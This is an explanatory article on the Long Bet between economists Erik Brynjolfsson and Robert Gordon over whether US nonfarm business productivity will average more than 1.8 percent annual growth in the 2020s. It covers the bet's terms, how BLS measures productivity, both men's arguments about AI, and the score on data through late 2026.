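# The Brynjolfsson–Gordon Long Bet on US Productivity Growth in the 2020s

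## What did Brynjolfsson and Gordon bet on, and how will the winner be decided?

Economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a public bet on how fast US labor productivity will grow during the 2020s. Labor productivity is the amount of goods and services an economy produces per hour of work. Over long periods, its growth largely determines how fast living standards can rise, so economists care about differences of a few tenths of a percentage point a year. Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and studies how information technology affects businesses, bet that productivity would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average. Gordon, a macroeconomist who has taught at Northwestern University since 1973, bet that it would not. Brynjolfsson expected artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up growth, while Gordon expected the slow growth of the 2010s to continue.

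### The terms

The two economists registered their bet on Long Bets, a website for predictions that take at least two years to settle. Brynjolfsson predicts that "Private Nonfarm business productivity growth will average over 1 ..." over the period "from the first quarter (Q1) of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029 (Q4)". The bet was in place by July 2021, when *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021), a blog post about Brynjolfsson's research, quoted these words.

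The stake is $400, which *The Coming Productivity Growth* describes as a donation that the loser will make to GiveWell charities. GiveWell recommends charities based on evidence of how much good they do. The standard procedure in the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* is slightly different. Both sides pay at least $200 each at the start. The foundation, a nonprofit that runs the site, invests the money and keeps half of the investment growth. At the end, it pays the stakes and the other half of the growth to a charity that the winner has named. Two minimum stakes come to $400, so the figure is probably the whole pot and not each man's share.

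Anyone can publish a prediction on Long Bets for $50 if they also publish an argument for it. A challenger has to supply a counterargument, and the challenge becomes a bet once both sides agree on the stakes and the foundation approves it. The odds are always even and there are no partial wins, so Gordon's win would be the same with growth of 1.7 percent or 0.5 percent. The prediction is for growth "over" 1.8 percent, so Gordon would also win at exactly 1.8. The two economists decide who won if both are alive at the end and agree, and otherwise the foundation decides.

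### What the statistic measures

The prediction doesn't specify a data source, but the obvious one is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes productivity figures every quarter. BLS calculates productivity by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of hours worked. The technical notes to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released September 3, explain what goes into each index.

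To measure output, BLS starts from gross domestic product (GDP) and subtracts general government, nonprofit institutions, households (including the housing that homeowners in effect provide to themselves) and farms. This leaves the nonfarm business sector, which made up about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. BLS excludes the same sectors from hours worked. The productivity measure therefore omits both the output and the hours of public school teachers and nurses at nonprofit hospitals. If AI doubled their productivity, the measure would not directly reflect it.

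The hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers, which covers the hours firms pay for. BLS uses a second survey to subtract paid time off and a household survey to add off-the-clock work. The household survey also supplies the hours of self-employed people and unpaid workers in family businesses. BLS weights all these hours equally, whatever the worker's skill or pay.

The August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) sets 2017 equal to 100 and puts 2025 output at 124.5 and hours at 105.7. Dividing output by hours gives 117.8, so an hour of work in the sector produced 17.8 percent more than in 2017. BLS reports quarterly changes as annualized rates, which show how much growth would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The 1.4 percent reported for the second quarter of 2026 was a rise of about 0.35 percent within the quarter.

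Output per hour can grow because people have more equipment, software and buildings to work with, which economists call capital deepening. It can also grow because the workforce becomes more skilled, an effect that BLS calls labor composition and estimates from workers' age, education and sex. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is what remains after BLS accounts for both. It reflects new technology, but also better organization, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more efficient uses.

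The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), an annual release, has the figures for a worked example. BLS weights capital and labor by their shares of total costs, which its numbers imply are roughly 0.4 and 0.6. In 2025 capital per hour grew 2.3 percent, labor composition 0.6 percent and TFP 0.8 percent. Labor productivity growth is then approximately:

(0.4 × 2.3) + (0.6 × 0.6) + 0.8 ≈ 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.1 percent

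The published figure was 2.2 percent. The sum is an approximation, and rounding adds to the gap.

The bet counts productivity growth from all of these sources equally. A company that buys more servers per employee can raise its labor productivity even if it uses them no better than before. Layoffs can also raise average productivity. In 2020 labor composition grew 2.8 percent because businesses shed their less skilled workers first. With labor weighted at 0.6, this added about 1.7 percentage points to that year's productivity growth. The effect partly reversed in 2021, when the economy reopened and labor composition fell 0.8 percent.

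### How high a bar is 1.8 percent?

Productivity in the nonfarm business sector has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so Brynjolfsson can win even if growth in the 2020s is below the postwar average. Growth has stayed above or below that average for long periods. *The Coming Productivity Growth* puts it at about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1995. Growth then picked up as the internet spread, and Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) put it at over 2.8 percent a year in the decade ending in 2005, after which it fell by half.

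| Period | Growth per year | Total rise if that pace lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1973 | about 2.8% | 31.8% |
| 1973 to 1995 | 1.5% | 16.1% |
| Decade ending in 2005 | over 2.8% | over 31.8% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | 16.1% |
| The 2010s, as Gordon cited them | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | 23.1% |
| Threshold of the bet | over 1.8% | over 19.5% |

The threshold lies between the rates of productivity growth seen in slow periods and in fast ones, so the two economists in effect disagree about whether the 2020s will be a slow decade or a fast one.

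According to *The Coming Productivity Growth*, Gordon objected that growth of 1.8 percent did not fit the historical record. His objection holds for the years just before the bet but not for the record since 1947. Gordon's benchmark was the 2010s rate of 1.1 percent. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's frequent co-author, points out in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that growth would have to speed up by more than 60 percent from that rate to reach 1.8 percent.

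The required speedup is only 20 percent when measured against the BLS figure of 1.5 percent a year for late 2007 to late 2019. Most of the difference between the two baselines probably comes from the choice of years. The BLS period includes 2008 and 2009, and productivity must have grown by about 3.5 percent a year in those two years for both averages to hold. Revisions to the data since Gordon made the argument may explain some of the rest. The 2010s are the natural comparison for a bet about the following decade, but productivity grew slowly in those years even compared with other slow periods, so the required speedup looks larger than it would against a longer baseline.

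In August 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus together gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning. They were answering *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, a question that copies the terms of the bet. Productivity growth since late 2019 was then running at 2.1 percent a year.

### Settling the bet

An average of 1.8 percent a year compounds, so the bet depends on whether productivity at the end of 2029 is far enough above its starting level. It is not entirely clear from the bet's wording what the starting level is.

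One reading counts growth beginning with the first quarter of 2020. Growth in that quarter is the change from the quarter before, so the starting level is that of the fourth quarter of 2019. The period then contains 40 quarters of growth, or ten years, and productivity must rise by more than 19.5 percent (1.018^10 ≈ 1.195). BLS also starts from the fourth quarter of 2019 when it measures growth over the current business cycle.

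Under the other reading, "from the first quarter" means from the level of productivity in that quarter. The start and finish are then 39 quarters, or 9.75 years, apart, so productivity must rise by more than 19.0 percent (1.018 to the power 9.75 is 1.190). Despite the lower threshold, this reading is easier for Brynjolfsson only if productivity grew at an annualized rate below 1.8 percent in the first quarter of 2020, because it leaves that quarter's growth out of the count.

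"Average" is slightly ambiguous too. Someone could add up the 40 annualized quarterly rates and divide by 40 instead of compounding them. The simple average is always a little higher than the compound rate when growth is uneven. In the four quarters of 2025, when the rates ranged from −0.9 to 5.2 percent, the simple average was 2.53 percent and the compound rate was 2.50 percent. Economists normally mean the compound rate when they give average growth over a decade, and a difference this small would matter only if the result were very close.

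The bet uses the term "private nonfarm business", which is the label of the annual series that BLS publishes with its TFP figures. That series leaves out government enterprises, which are public bodies that sell goods or services, such as the Postal Service. The quarterly series, called "nonfarm business", includes them. Only the quarterly series can settle the bet, because the bet begins and ends in particular quarters. The choice of series has made almost no difference so far. Both show growth of 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 3.0 percent in 2024. For 2025, the annual series shows 2.2 percent and the quarterly series 2.1 percent, but the annual figure dates from March 2026 and the quarterly one from August, after BLS had revised its data.

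Those revisions complicate the bet more than the label does. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annualized growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent. By August the bureau had cut that figure to 1.6 percent and its figure for growth over all of 2025, measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, from 2.8 to 2.5 percent. A 0.3-point change in one year's growth moves the ten-year average by about 0.03 of a percentage point. The bureau should publish its first figure for the last quarter of 2029 early in 2030 and will keep revising it, but the prediction does not specify which version counts.

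Rounding could also cause a dispute, because BLS rounds the growth rates in its releases to one decimal place. An average of 1.84 percent would appear as 1.8, although it is above the threshold and amounts to a rise of 20.0 percent over ten years. BLS also publishes the underlying index to three decimal places, so the two economists could calculate the average themselves. If they still disagreed, the Long Now Foundation would have to choose a starting quarter, a version of the data and a rule for rounding.

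The terms of the bet don't mention AI. Brynjolfsson's argument for his prediction relies heavily on it, but he wins if productivity grows fast enough for any reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technology as one of many influences on labor productivity, along with capital investment, the use of existing capacity, managerial skill and the makeup of the workforce. Brynjolfsson could win after a decade of heavy investment and full employment, with little help from AI. Gordon would win if AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth that would otherwise have been 1.2 percent.

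## Why did the two economists expect different things from AI?

When they made the bet, both economists knew that digital technology had improved quickly for 15 years while US productivity growth had been slow. Brynjolfsson believed that AI's benefits were coming late, as electricity's had. Gordon believed that slow growth was normal for an economy whose most important inventions were behind it, and that AI would not change this.

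### Brynjolfsson: the biggest technologies pay off late

Brynjolfsson's argument starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. For example, the steam engine's most important early use was pumping water out of coal mines, but it later powered factories, steamships and railroads. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, argue that AI is also a general-purpose technology. Much work involves some kind of prediction, such as working out which disease a patient has or which product a customer will want, and AI systems can learn to make such predictions from examples.

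Electricity is the main precedent for a delay. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (2025), an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, Brynjolfsson retold the history that Paul David had pieced together from factory records. Factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but large productivity gains took another 30 to 40 years. At first, owners put one big motor where the steam engine had been and changed little else. Managers took about a generation to realize that, because motors could be any size, they could arrange machines to suit the flow of materials. The new layouts made assembly lines possible and, according to David, at least doubled productivity.

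Brynjolfsson expected AI to raise productivity sooner than electricity did. He told Marketplace in a 2025 radio report, *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, that using AI takes no specialized hardware or skills. In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) add that firms can roll it out as software over the existing internet. ChatGPT, for example, gained 100 million users in two months.

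Those arguments came after the bet. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Brynjolfsson's 2021 case was broader. *The Coming Productivity Growth* lists three reasons. Technology was advancing, especially AI but also renewable energy and biomedicine. The pandemic had sped up firms' move into e-commerce, telemedicine and remote work. And government stimulus would lower unemployment and raise wages, giving firms more reason to save labor.

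### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson also has an explanation for why measured productivity can get worse during the delay. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to redesign processes, train staff and develop new business models. Economists call the results intangible capital, because they have lasting value but no physical form. Official statistics leave much of this capital out of investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) work out how this omission affects productivity figures in *The Productivity J-Curve*.

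Suppose a firm uses 100 hours of work a year to make 100 units of a product. In the second year its staff spend 5 of their 100 hours redesigning how they work, and output falls to 95. The statistics show the lost output but not the value of the redesign. In the third year all 100 hours go back into production, and the new process yields 108 units.

| Year | Hours in production | Hours on redesign | Measured output | Measured productivity growth | Growth if the redesign counted as 5 units of output |
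|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | −5.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 108 | +13.7% | +8.0% |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 108 | 0% | 0% |

Measured productivity drops and then jumps, tracing a J on a graph, although the new process is only 8 percent better than the old one. The official figures show the correct total gain in labor productivity but at the wrong time. They also overstate total factor productivity (TFP) from the third year on. The new process contributes to output much as an extra machine would, but the statistics don't include it in the firm's capital, so they count its contribution as TFP.

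In a whole economy, some firms are redesigning while others are already benefiting, so the error depends on how fast investment is growing. For a single type of capital, the formula in *The Productivity J-Curve* amounts to:

understatement of TFP growth = (uncounted investment per dollar of counted investment) × (counted investment as a share of output) × (growth rate of investment − growth rate of the capital stock)

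Suppose every dollar firms spend on AI equipment and software comes with three dollars of spending on redesign and training that official figures don't count, and that the counted spending equals 1 percent of output. If investment grows by 40 percent a year and the capital stock by 20 percent, official figures understate TFP growth by 3 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5 percent while the capital stock grows by 15 percent, the figures overstate TFP growth by 0.3 points. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate.

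Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used stock prices to estimate the size of the effect. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may be its intangible capital. A later version of *The Productivity J-Curve* puts the true level of TFP 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017. This implies that official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The correction is small compared with the halving of labor productivity growth after the mid-2000s. It is also uncertain, because stock prices reflect market power and investors' optimism as well as intangible capital.

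Most of this correction comes from software. In the 2018 version, the three economists considered whether uncounted AI investment could explain the shortfall in output in 2017. Firms would have needed to invest $107 billion in uncounted AI, about three to four times the visible AI investment. The economists found this plausible for 2017 but thought AI unlikely to explain much of the shortfall in earlier years. The J-curve for AI was therefore mostly a forecast when Brynjolfsson made the bet.

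### From one call center to the whole economy

Brynjolfsson later found large gains from generative AI, which produces content such as text, code and images. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a Fortune 500 software firm. The agents got access to an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. During customer chats, the assistant, built on an OpenAI language model, suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore.

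Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30 percent for less experienced and less skilled agents. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. When the software went down, agents who had used it still did better than before they had it, so they had probably learned from its suggestions. An earlier version of *Generative AI at Work* reported gains of 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices, the source of the 34 percent in the Marketplace report.

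A gain of 15 percent in one job adds far less to national productivity. Under Hulten's theorem, the national effect is roughly the gain multiplied by the sector's share of the economy. The 2019 chapter by Brynjolfsson and colleagues counts about 2.2 million call-center workers among 122 million private nonfarm employees, or 1.8 percent. If all of them became 15 percent more productive, national productivity would rise by about 0.27 percent in total, or less than 0.03 points a year over a decade. The true figure is probably lower if these workers earn less than average, because the theorem weights sectors by economic value, not headcount. The study covers a single firm and states that it was not designed to measure effects on the whole economy.

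Replacing workers has a larger effect than assisting them, but the effect of automating a single occupation is still limited. In an example from the same chapter, self-driving vehicles cut the number of professional drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million over ten years. The economy would then produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million, which would add 0.17 points a year to productivity growth. Automating 60 percent of call-center jobs would add another 0.1. Brynjolfsson's argument therefore depends on AI being useful across most of the economy, which is why it matters whether AI is a general-purpose technology.

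In an illustration by Baily and colleagues, broad use of AI makes people who work mainly with information 30 percent more productive "over a decade or two". If their work accounts for 60 percent of the economy, overall productivity rises by 18 percent. Whether this takes one decade or two could decide the bet. Suppose the gains began in mid-2023 and built up steadily. By the end of 2029, they would have added about 1.1 percentage points to the bet's ten-year average if the full gain took ten years, but only about 0.55 if it took twenty. If productivity otherwise grew at the 2010s rate of 1.1 percent a year, Brynjolfsson would win only in the ten-year case.

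Baily and colleagues expect a further gain because scientists and managers would also innovate faster. In their example, making these workers 20 percent more productive raises productivity growth from 2.0 to 2.4 percent a year. They consider this effect more important in the long run, but it would have little time to build up before the bet ends.

### Gordon: the great inventions came only once

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, a 2016 history of US living standards since the Civil War, Gordon argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed life on a scale that "cannot be repeated". They included electric light, the internal combustion engine, running water, the telephone and antibiotics. In *The end of economic growth* (2016), an extract from the book, he says they freed people from household drudgery, darkness and isolation.

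Many such changes can happen only once because they have a natural end point. A country can move from the farm to the city only once, and a house that is already warm in winter and cool in summer can't get much more comfortable. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) gives the example of travel speed, which rose from that of horses and sailing ships in 1820 to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958.

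Gordon credits these inventions with five decades of fast growth. By his figures, which cover the whole economy, not just nonfarm business, productivity grew 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970. Computers brought only one decade of faster growth. The rate rose from 1.5 percent in 1970–1996 to 2.4 percent in 1996–2006, then fell to 0.9 percent in 2006–2016. (Other economists end the boom in 2004.) Personal computers, spreadsheets and the internet transformed office work, but they did less for manufacturing, construction, transportation, education and health care. By 2006 most offices had made the change.

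Smartphones and social networks arrived in the slow decade. Gordon argues that they mainly benefit consumers, who get videos, games and messages free, so little of their value enters GDP. Brynjolfsson agrees that the statistics miss most of this value, though he told Krugman that he no longer thinks mismeasurement is the main cause of the slowdown. Gordon points out that the statistics also missed much of the value of earlier advances, such as refrigerators and the conquest of infectious disease. The official figures will decide the bet, so free services can help Brynjolfsson win only if they also make businesses more productive.

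Gordon wrote in 2018 that AI "is nothing new". He said that airline websites, automated telephone menus and Amazon's book recommendations already used it, and that it had been replacing jobs for at least two decades without a surge in productivity. He described playing "find the robot", a game in which he looked for robots in the shops, hotels and hospitals he visited and never found one. He also cited a survey in which business leaders estimated that big data and advanced analytics had improved their revenues or costs by less than 1 percent. He concluded that AI would replace jobs steadily and slowly.

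Gordon's view had changed little by 2025, when he told Marketplace that AI was "not going to be a revolution". He expected it to raise productivity, but less than electricity or computers had, and he doubted it could automate enough work to matter much nationally. He called smartphones and apps minor compared with the change from horses to trucks or from trains to airplanes. He also said he would be happy for the economy if AI surprised him.

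### The headwinds

Gordon adds in his book that "headwinds" will hold growth back whatever happens to technology: stagnating education, an aging population, rising inequality, and student and federal debt. He quantifies some of them in his 2018 paper, and not all of them are relevant to the bet.

Of the drags on growth that Gordon identifies, slower gains in education matter most for productivity, because better-educated workers produce more per hour. Average schooling rose from 7.6 years in 1915 to 12.5 in 1980, but only to 14.0 by 2016. Once nearly everyone finishes high school, rising graduation rates can no longer add to growth. Gordon cites estimates that education added 0.25 percentage points a year to growth from 1990 to 2014 and would add only 0.10 from 2014 to 2024. The loss of 0.15 points a year would help Gordon if the bet is close, but it is a small part of the difference between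 fast and slow decades.

Aging mainly reduces the number of people at work. The share of adults in the labor force fell by 3.2 percentage points between 2007 and 2017, and aging accounts for 2.5 of those points. Fewer workers produce less total output, but the bet is about output per hour, which aging affects only indirectly, if at all. Gordon suggests one indirect effect, that firms with fewer new workers buy less new equipment.

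Inequality affects who receives the gains. From 1970 to 2014, the average pre-tax income of American adults grew by 1.3 percent a year, but for the bottom 90 percent it grew by only 0.8 percent. Productivity is an average, so it can rise quickly even when most people benefit little. Student debt may hurt productivity if, as Gordon argues, it stops graduates from starting companies, but he doesn't estimate by how much. The main risk from federal debt is higher taxes and lower benefits in the future. The headwinds are therefore better evidence that living standards will disappoint than that Gordon will win the bet.

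### Weighing the two arguments

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors argued in their 2019 chapter that slow growth in the past is a poor reason to expect slow growth in the future. They compared US productivity growth over ten-year periods since 1948 with growth in the ten years before, and found that growth in one decade explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the next. Their equation, taken literally, predicts growth of about 2.0 percent a year after a decade at 1.1 percent (1.949 + 0.0857 × 1.1 ≈ 2.04). At that rate, Brynjolfsson would win the bet without an extra boost from AI. But the prediction is very uncertain because the data contain fewer than seven separate decades.

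Gordon relies on the trend, but he also gives a reason for the slowdown that could still hold in the 2020s. He needs evidence that AI is more like the smartphone than like electricity, and his 2018 examples don't provide it. Telephone menus and book recommendations do narrow jobs, while generative AI can draft a contract, write software or advise a customer-support agent. Two decades of AI without a productivity boom are also weak evidence against Brynjolfsson, because electric motors hadn't produced one by 1900 either. Gordon's doubt about the share of work that AI can automate is a better argument, because by Hulten's theorem even a very large gain has little effect on the national figure if it is confined to a small part of the economy.

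Brynjolfsson's J-curve argument is hard to disprove because rising productivity can be attributed to AI and stagnation to firms still investing in it. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020), in *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, acknowledge that optimism about new technologies is hard to falsify until those technologies have had decades to develop. They also write, "We do not know for sure when (or if) productivity growth is coming." The bet avoids this problem by setting a deadline, so Brynjolfsson loses if growth has been too slow by the end of 2029, even if a boom follows in 2030.

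That date makes the electricity precedent a problem for Brynjolfsson, because a 30-year delay from the release of ChatGPT would put the payoff in about 2052. The precedent supports his view that AI will eventually matter, but he wins the bet only if AI spreads much faster than electricity did or if growth is high for other reasons. The J-curve could also work against him, because if firms spend the late 2020s reorganizing around AI, the uncounted effort will lower measured productivity just as the bet ends. Brynjolfsson told Krugman that he had always expected the gains in the second half of the decade. He has also started a company, Workhelix, that helps businesses adopt AI, and said he was trying to improve his odds by advising managers.

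### The size of the disagreement

The two men disagreed by about one percentage point of annual productivity growth. Brynjolfsson told Krugman that AI would add between a few tenths of a point and a full point a year. A full point added to the 2010s rate would roughly double the rise in output per hour over ten years, from 12 to 23 percent. That would greatly affect wages and public finances, but US productivity has grown that fast before.

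Some people expect AI to do far more. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others agreed to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15 percent in one year by the end of 2033. The terms measure growth from the highest level reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At 1.4 percent a year, GDP per person would take ten years to rise that much. If productivity grew at that rate, Brynjolfsson would lose his bet.

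MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and one other person. At those odds, MacAskill's side would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent, so its members could have taken the bet even if they thought they would probably lose.

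## Who is winning, with data through the third quarter of 2026?

Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published on November 5, 2026. It now has to grow by a little over 0.9 percent a year until the end of 2029 for Brynjolfsson to win. Gordon said in May 2026 that he expected to lose.

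### The decade so far

| Period | Productivity | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.2% | −2.7% | −7.5% |
| 2021 | 2.1% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| 2022 | −1.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| First quarter of 2026, annualized | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annualized | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualized | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

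The rows from 2023 onward are the November figures. Those for 2021 and 2022 come from the March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics release, and later revisions may have changed them slightly. The 2020 row is calculated from the quarterly series in the bureau's *Labor productivity, output, and hours worked indexes, nonfarm business*.

Productivity jumped early in the decade for reasons that had little to do with technology. In the second quarter of 2020, output fell 9.5 percent from the quarter before, but hours worked fell 13.7 percent, so output per hour rose 4.9 percent. Businesses later added hours faster than output, and productivity fell in 2022. By the end of that year, productivity had grown by only 1.5 percent a year since late 2019, and Gordon was ahead.

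Since then productivity has grown by about 2.7 percent a year. In the third quarter of 2023 its level rose above the path implied by steady growth of 1.8 percent a year, and on current data it has stayed above that path. In the third quarter of 2026 businesses' output was 5.9 percent above its 2024 average, while hours worked were only 0.6 percent above theirs.

Single quarters of productivity growth are too erratic to show much. In 2025 the annualized rate was −0.1 percent in the first quarter and 4.5 percent in the third. Over the first three quarters of 2026, the quarterly rate rose from 1.4 to 2.1 to 3.6 percent, but growth over the previous four quarters slowed from 2.8 to 2.3 to 2.1 percent because two very strong quarters in mid-2025 were dropping out of the comparison. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* estimated underlying trend growth at 2.5 percent in early 2026, the strongest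 since the revival of 1997 to 2005.

Manufacturing has contributed little. Its productivity index was 100.6 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 100 in 2017, although BLS measures manufacturing output differently from output in the wider sector and warns against comparing the two directly.

Hourly compensation also lagged behind productivity in the year to the third quarter, rising 1.0 percent after inflation while productivity rose 2.1 percent. Workers' share of output was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These figures don't affect the bet, but they fit Gordon's argument that productivity can grow without most people benefiting much.

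### How fast must productivity grow from here?

Because the bet is about an average, fast growth early in the decade reduces what Brynjolfsson needs later. The productivity index was 105.102 in the fourth quarter of 2019. Ten years of growth at 1.8 percent would take it to:

105.102 × 1.018^10 ≈ 125.6

The index had reached 121.9 by the third quarter of 2026, so it has to rise by another 3.1 percent in the remaining 3.25 years. The required annual rate is:

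(125.63 ÷ 121.9)^(1/3.25) − 1 ≈ 0.93 percent

Measuring growth from the level in the first quarter of 2020 makes the bet easier for Brynjolfsson to win, because productivity fell at an annualized rate of 1.6 percent that quarter.

| | Starting from Q4 2019 | Starting from Q1 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Index at the start | 105.102 | 104.679 |
| Growth so far | 2.2% a year | 2.4% a year |
| Index that must be exceeded in Q4 2029 | 125.6 | 124.6 |
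| Rise needed from 121.9 | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Growth needed per year | 0.93% | 0.67% |

The starting values come from data published in early 2026, and BLS has since slightly revised earlier years. These revisions should matter little, because an error of 0.1 in the starting index would change the required growth rate by about 0.03 percentage points.

Brynjolfsson needs productivity to grow by 0.9 percent a year, a slow rate by recent standards, over the 13 quarters left in the bet. Productivity grew more slowly than that in only two of the 22 overlapping 13-quarter periods between the start of 2017 and the third quarter of 2025. Both began in mid-2020, when the pandemic had temporarily raised productivity. The 2010s are less favorable to him, because productivity grew by only 1.1 percent a year on average and probably by less than 0.9 percent in some periods.

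### How revisions have moved the score

BLS first estimated annualized productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent. Less than three weeks later it cut the figure to 1.8 percent because its estimate of output growth had dropped from 2.6 to 1.5 percent, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Further revisions lowered the figure to 1.6 percent by August 2026 and 1.2 percent in November. BLS raised its estimates for the next two quarters. The first quarter of 2026 went from 0.3 to 0.8 percent in August and then to 1.4 percent, and the second quarter went from 1.4 percent in August to 2.1 percent in November.

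A downward revision to one quarter's growth doesn't necessarily hurt Brynjolfsson's chances, because the bet depends on the final level of productivity. Between August and November, BLS lowered its estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 but raised the productivity index for that quarter from 119.4 to 119.8, because it had revised earlier quarters upward.

Two larger revisions in 2026 helped Brynjolfsson. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics incorporated more complete employment data and found that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. Output was unchanged, so productivity was higher, which helped raise the growth rate since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. The rate had fallen to 2.1 percent by August, according to the bureau.

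The second revision followed the annual update of the national accounts in September, which revised output figures as far back as 2021. BLS raised its estimates of productivity growth from 3.0 to 3.2 percent for 2024 and from 2.1 to 2.3 percent for 2025, and lowered its estimate for 2023 from 2.1 to 2.0 percent. Over the year, revisions raised the index for the third quarter of 2025 by 1.3 percent, from 118.0 to 119.5.

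Based on the August data, productivity had to grow by 1.3 percent a year to reach the threshold, counting from the fourth quarter of 2019. The November data reduced this to 0.9 percent. More than half of the drop came from revisions to earlier quarters, and the rest came from strong growth in the third quarter.

BLS is due to publish a revised third-quarter figure on December 8, 2026. That revision alone is unlikely to matter much. If the bureau cut the quarter's annualized growth from 3.6 to 2.6 percent, the index would be about 0.25 percent lower and the required growth rate would rise to about 1.0 percent.

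### Gordon's concession and the forecasts

Gordon told Bloomberg in May 2026 that he was "clearly going to lose", according to the staffing firm Kelly Education's summary of the story. Earlier that year, McAfee wrote in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that Brynjolfsson, his co-author, was not yet claiming victory.

The concession doesn't end the bet, but it may settle most of what was at stake, since Brynjolfsson had told Marketplace that the two men's reputations mattered more than the $400.

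Gordon conceded when the numbers were less favorable to Brynjolfsson than they are now. Based on the data available then, productivity still had to grow by about 1.3 percent a year, counting from late 2019, for Brynjolfsson to win. If growth had returned to the 2010s rate of 1.1 percent, Gordon would have won narrowly, so he had probably stopped expecting such a slowdown.

His view of AI seems to have changed too. In the same story, Gordon estimated that about a third of US white-collar jobs would be transformed or eliminated within five years. He found it harder to say how long AI would take to create new jobs. Fourteen months earlier, he had said that AI would not be a revolution.

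The estimate is hard to test because it combines jobs that AI transforms with jobs it eliminates. It would count a lawyer who uses AI to draft contracts together with one who loses a job because the firm no longer needs anyone to draft them. The estimate's five-year period also runs to 2031, so much of the change could come after the bet ends.

Forecasters on Metaculus were less sure than Gordon that Brynjolfsson would win. In August they gave him a 66 percent chance, which was reasonable then because he would still have lost if growth had returned to its 2010s rate. That estimate looks too low after the November data. It was also a weak guide to informed opinion because it came from only 14 forecasters.

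### What could still reverse the result?

A slowdown is the most obvious way for Gordon to win, but it would have to be severe. The table shows the average that would result from different growth rates between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2029.

| Growth per year from here | Final average, starting from Q4 2019 | Final average, starting from Q1 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.49% | 1.57% |
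| 0.5% | 1.66% | 1.74% |
| 1.1%, Gordon's figure for the 2010s | 1.86% | 1.95% |
| 1.5%, the rate from late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.99% | 2.08% |
| 2.2%, the rate since late 2019 | 2.21% | 2.31% |

If productivity growth returned to its 2010s rate, Gordon would now narrowly lose, even on the starting date that favors him. The index would finish at about 126.3, which is 0.5 percent above the threshold.

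A recession would help Gordon only if output fell faster than hours. In 2020 hours fell faster, so productivity rose, and it also grew quickly in 2008 and 2009. Heavy layoffs in a 2029 recession could even help Brynjolfsson by raising productivity just as the bet ended.

Gordon needs a fall in productivity like the one in the first half of 2022. Over those two quarters, output fell by 0.6 percent, hours rose by 1.5 percent, and productivity fell by 2.0 percent. If that happened again from the third quarter of 2026, Brynjolfsson would have less than three years left, and productivity would have to grow by about 1.9 percent a year to reach the threshold, measured from late 2019. That is close to its pace so far this decade.

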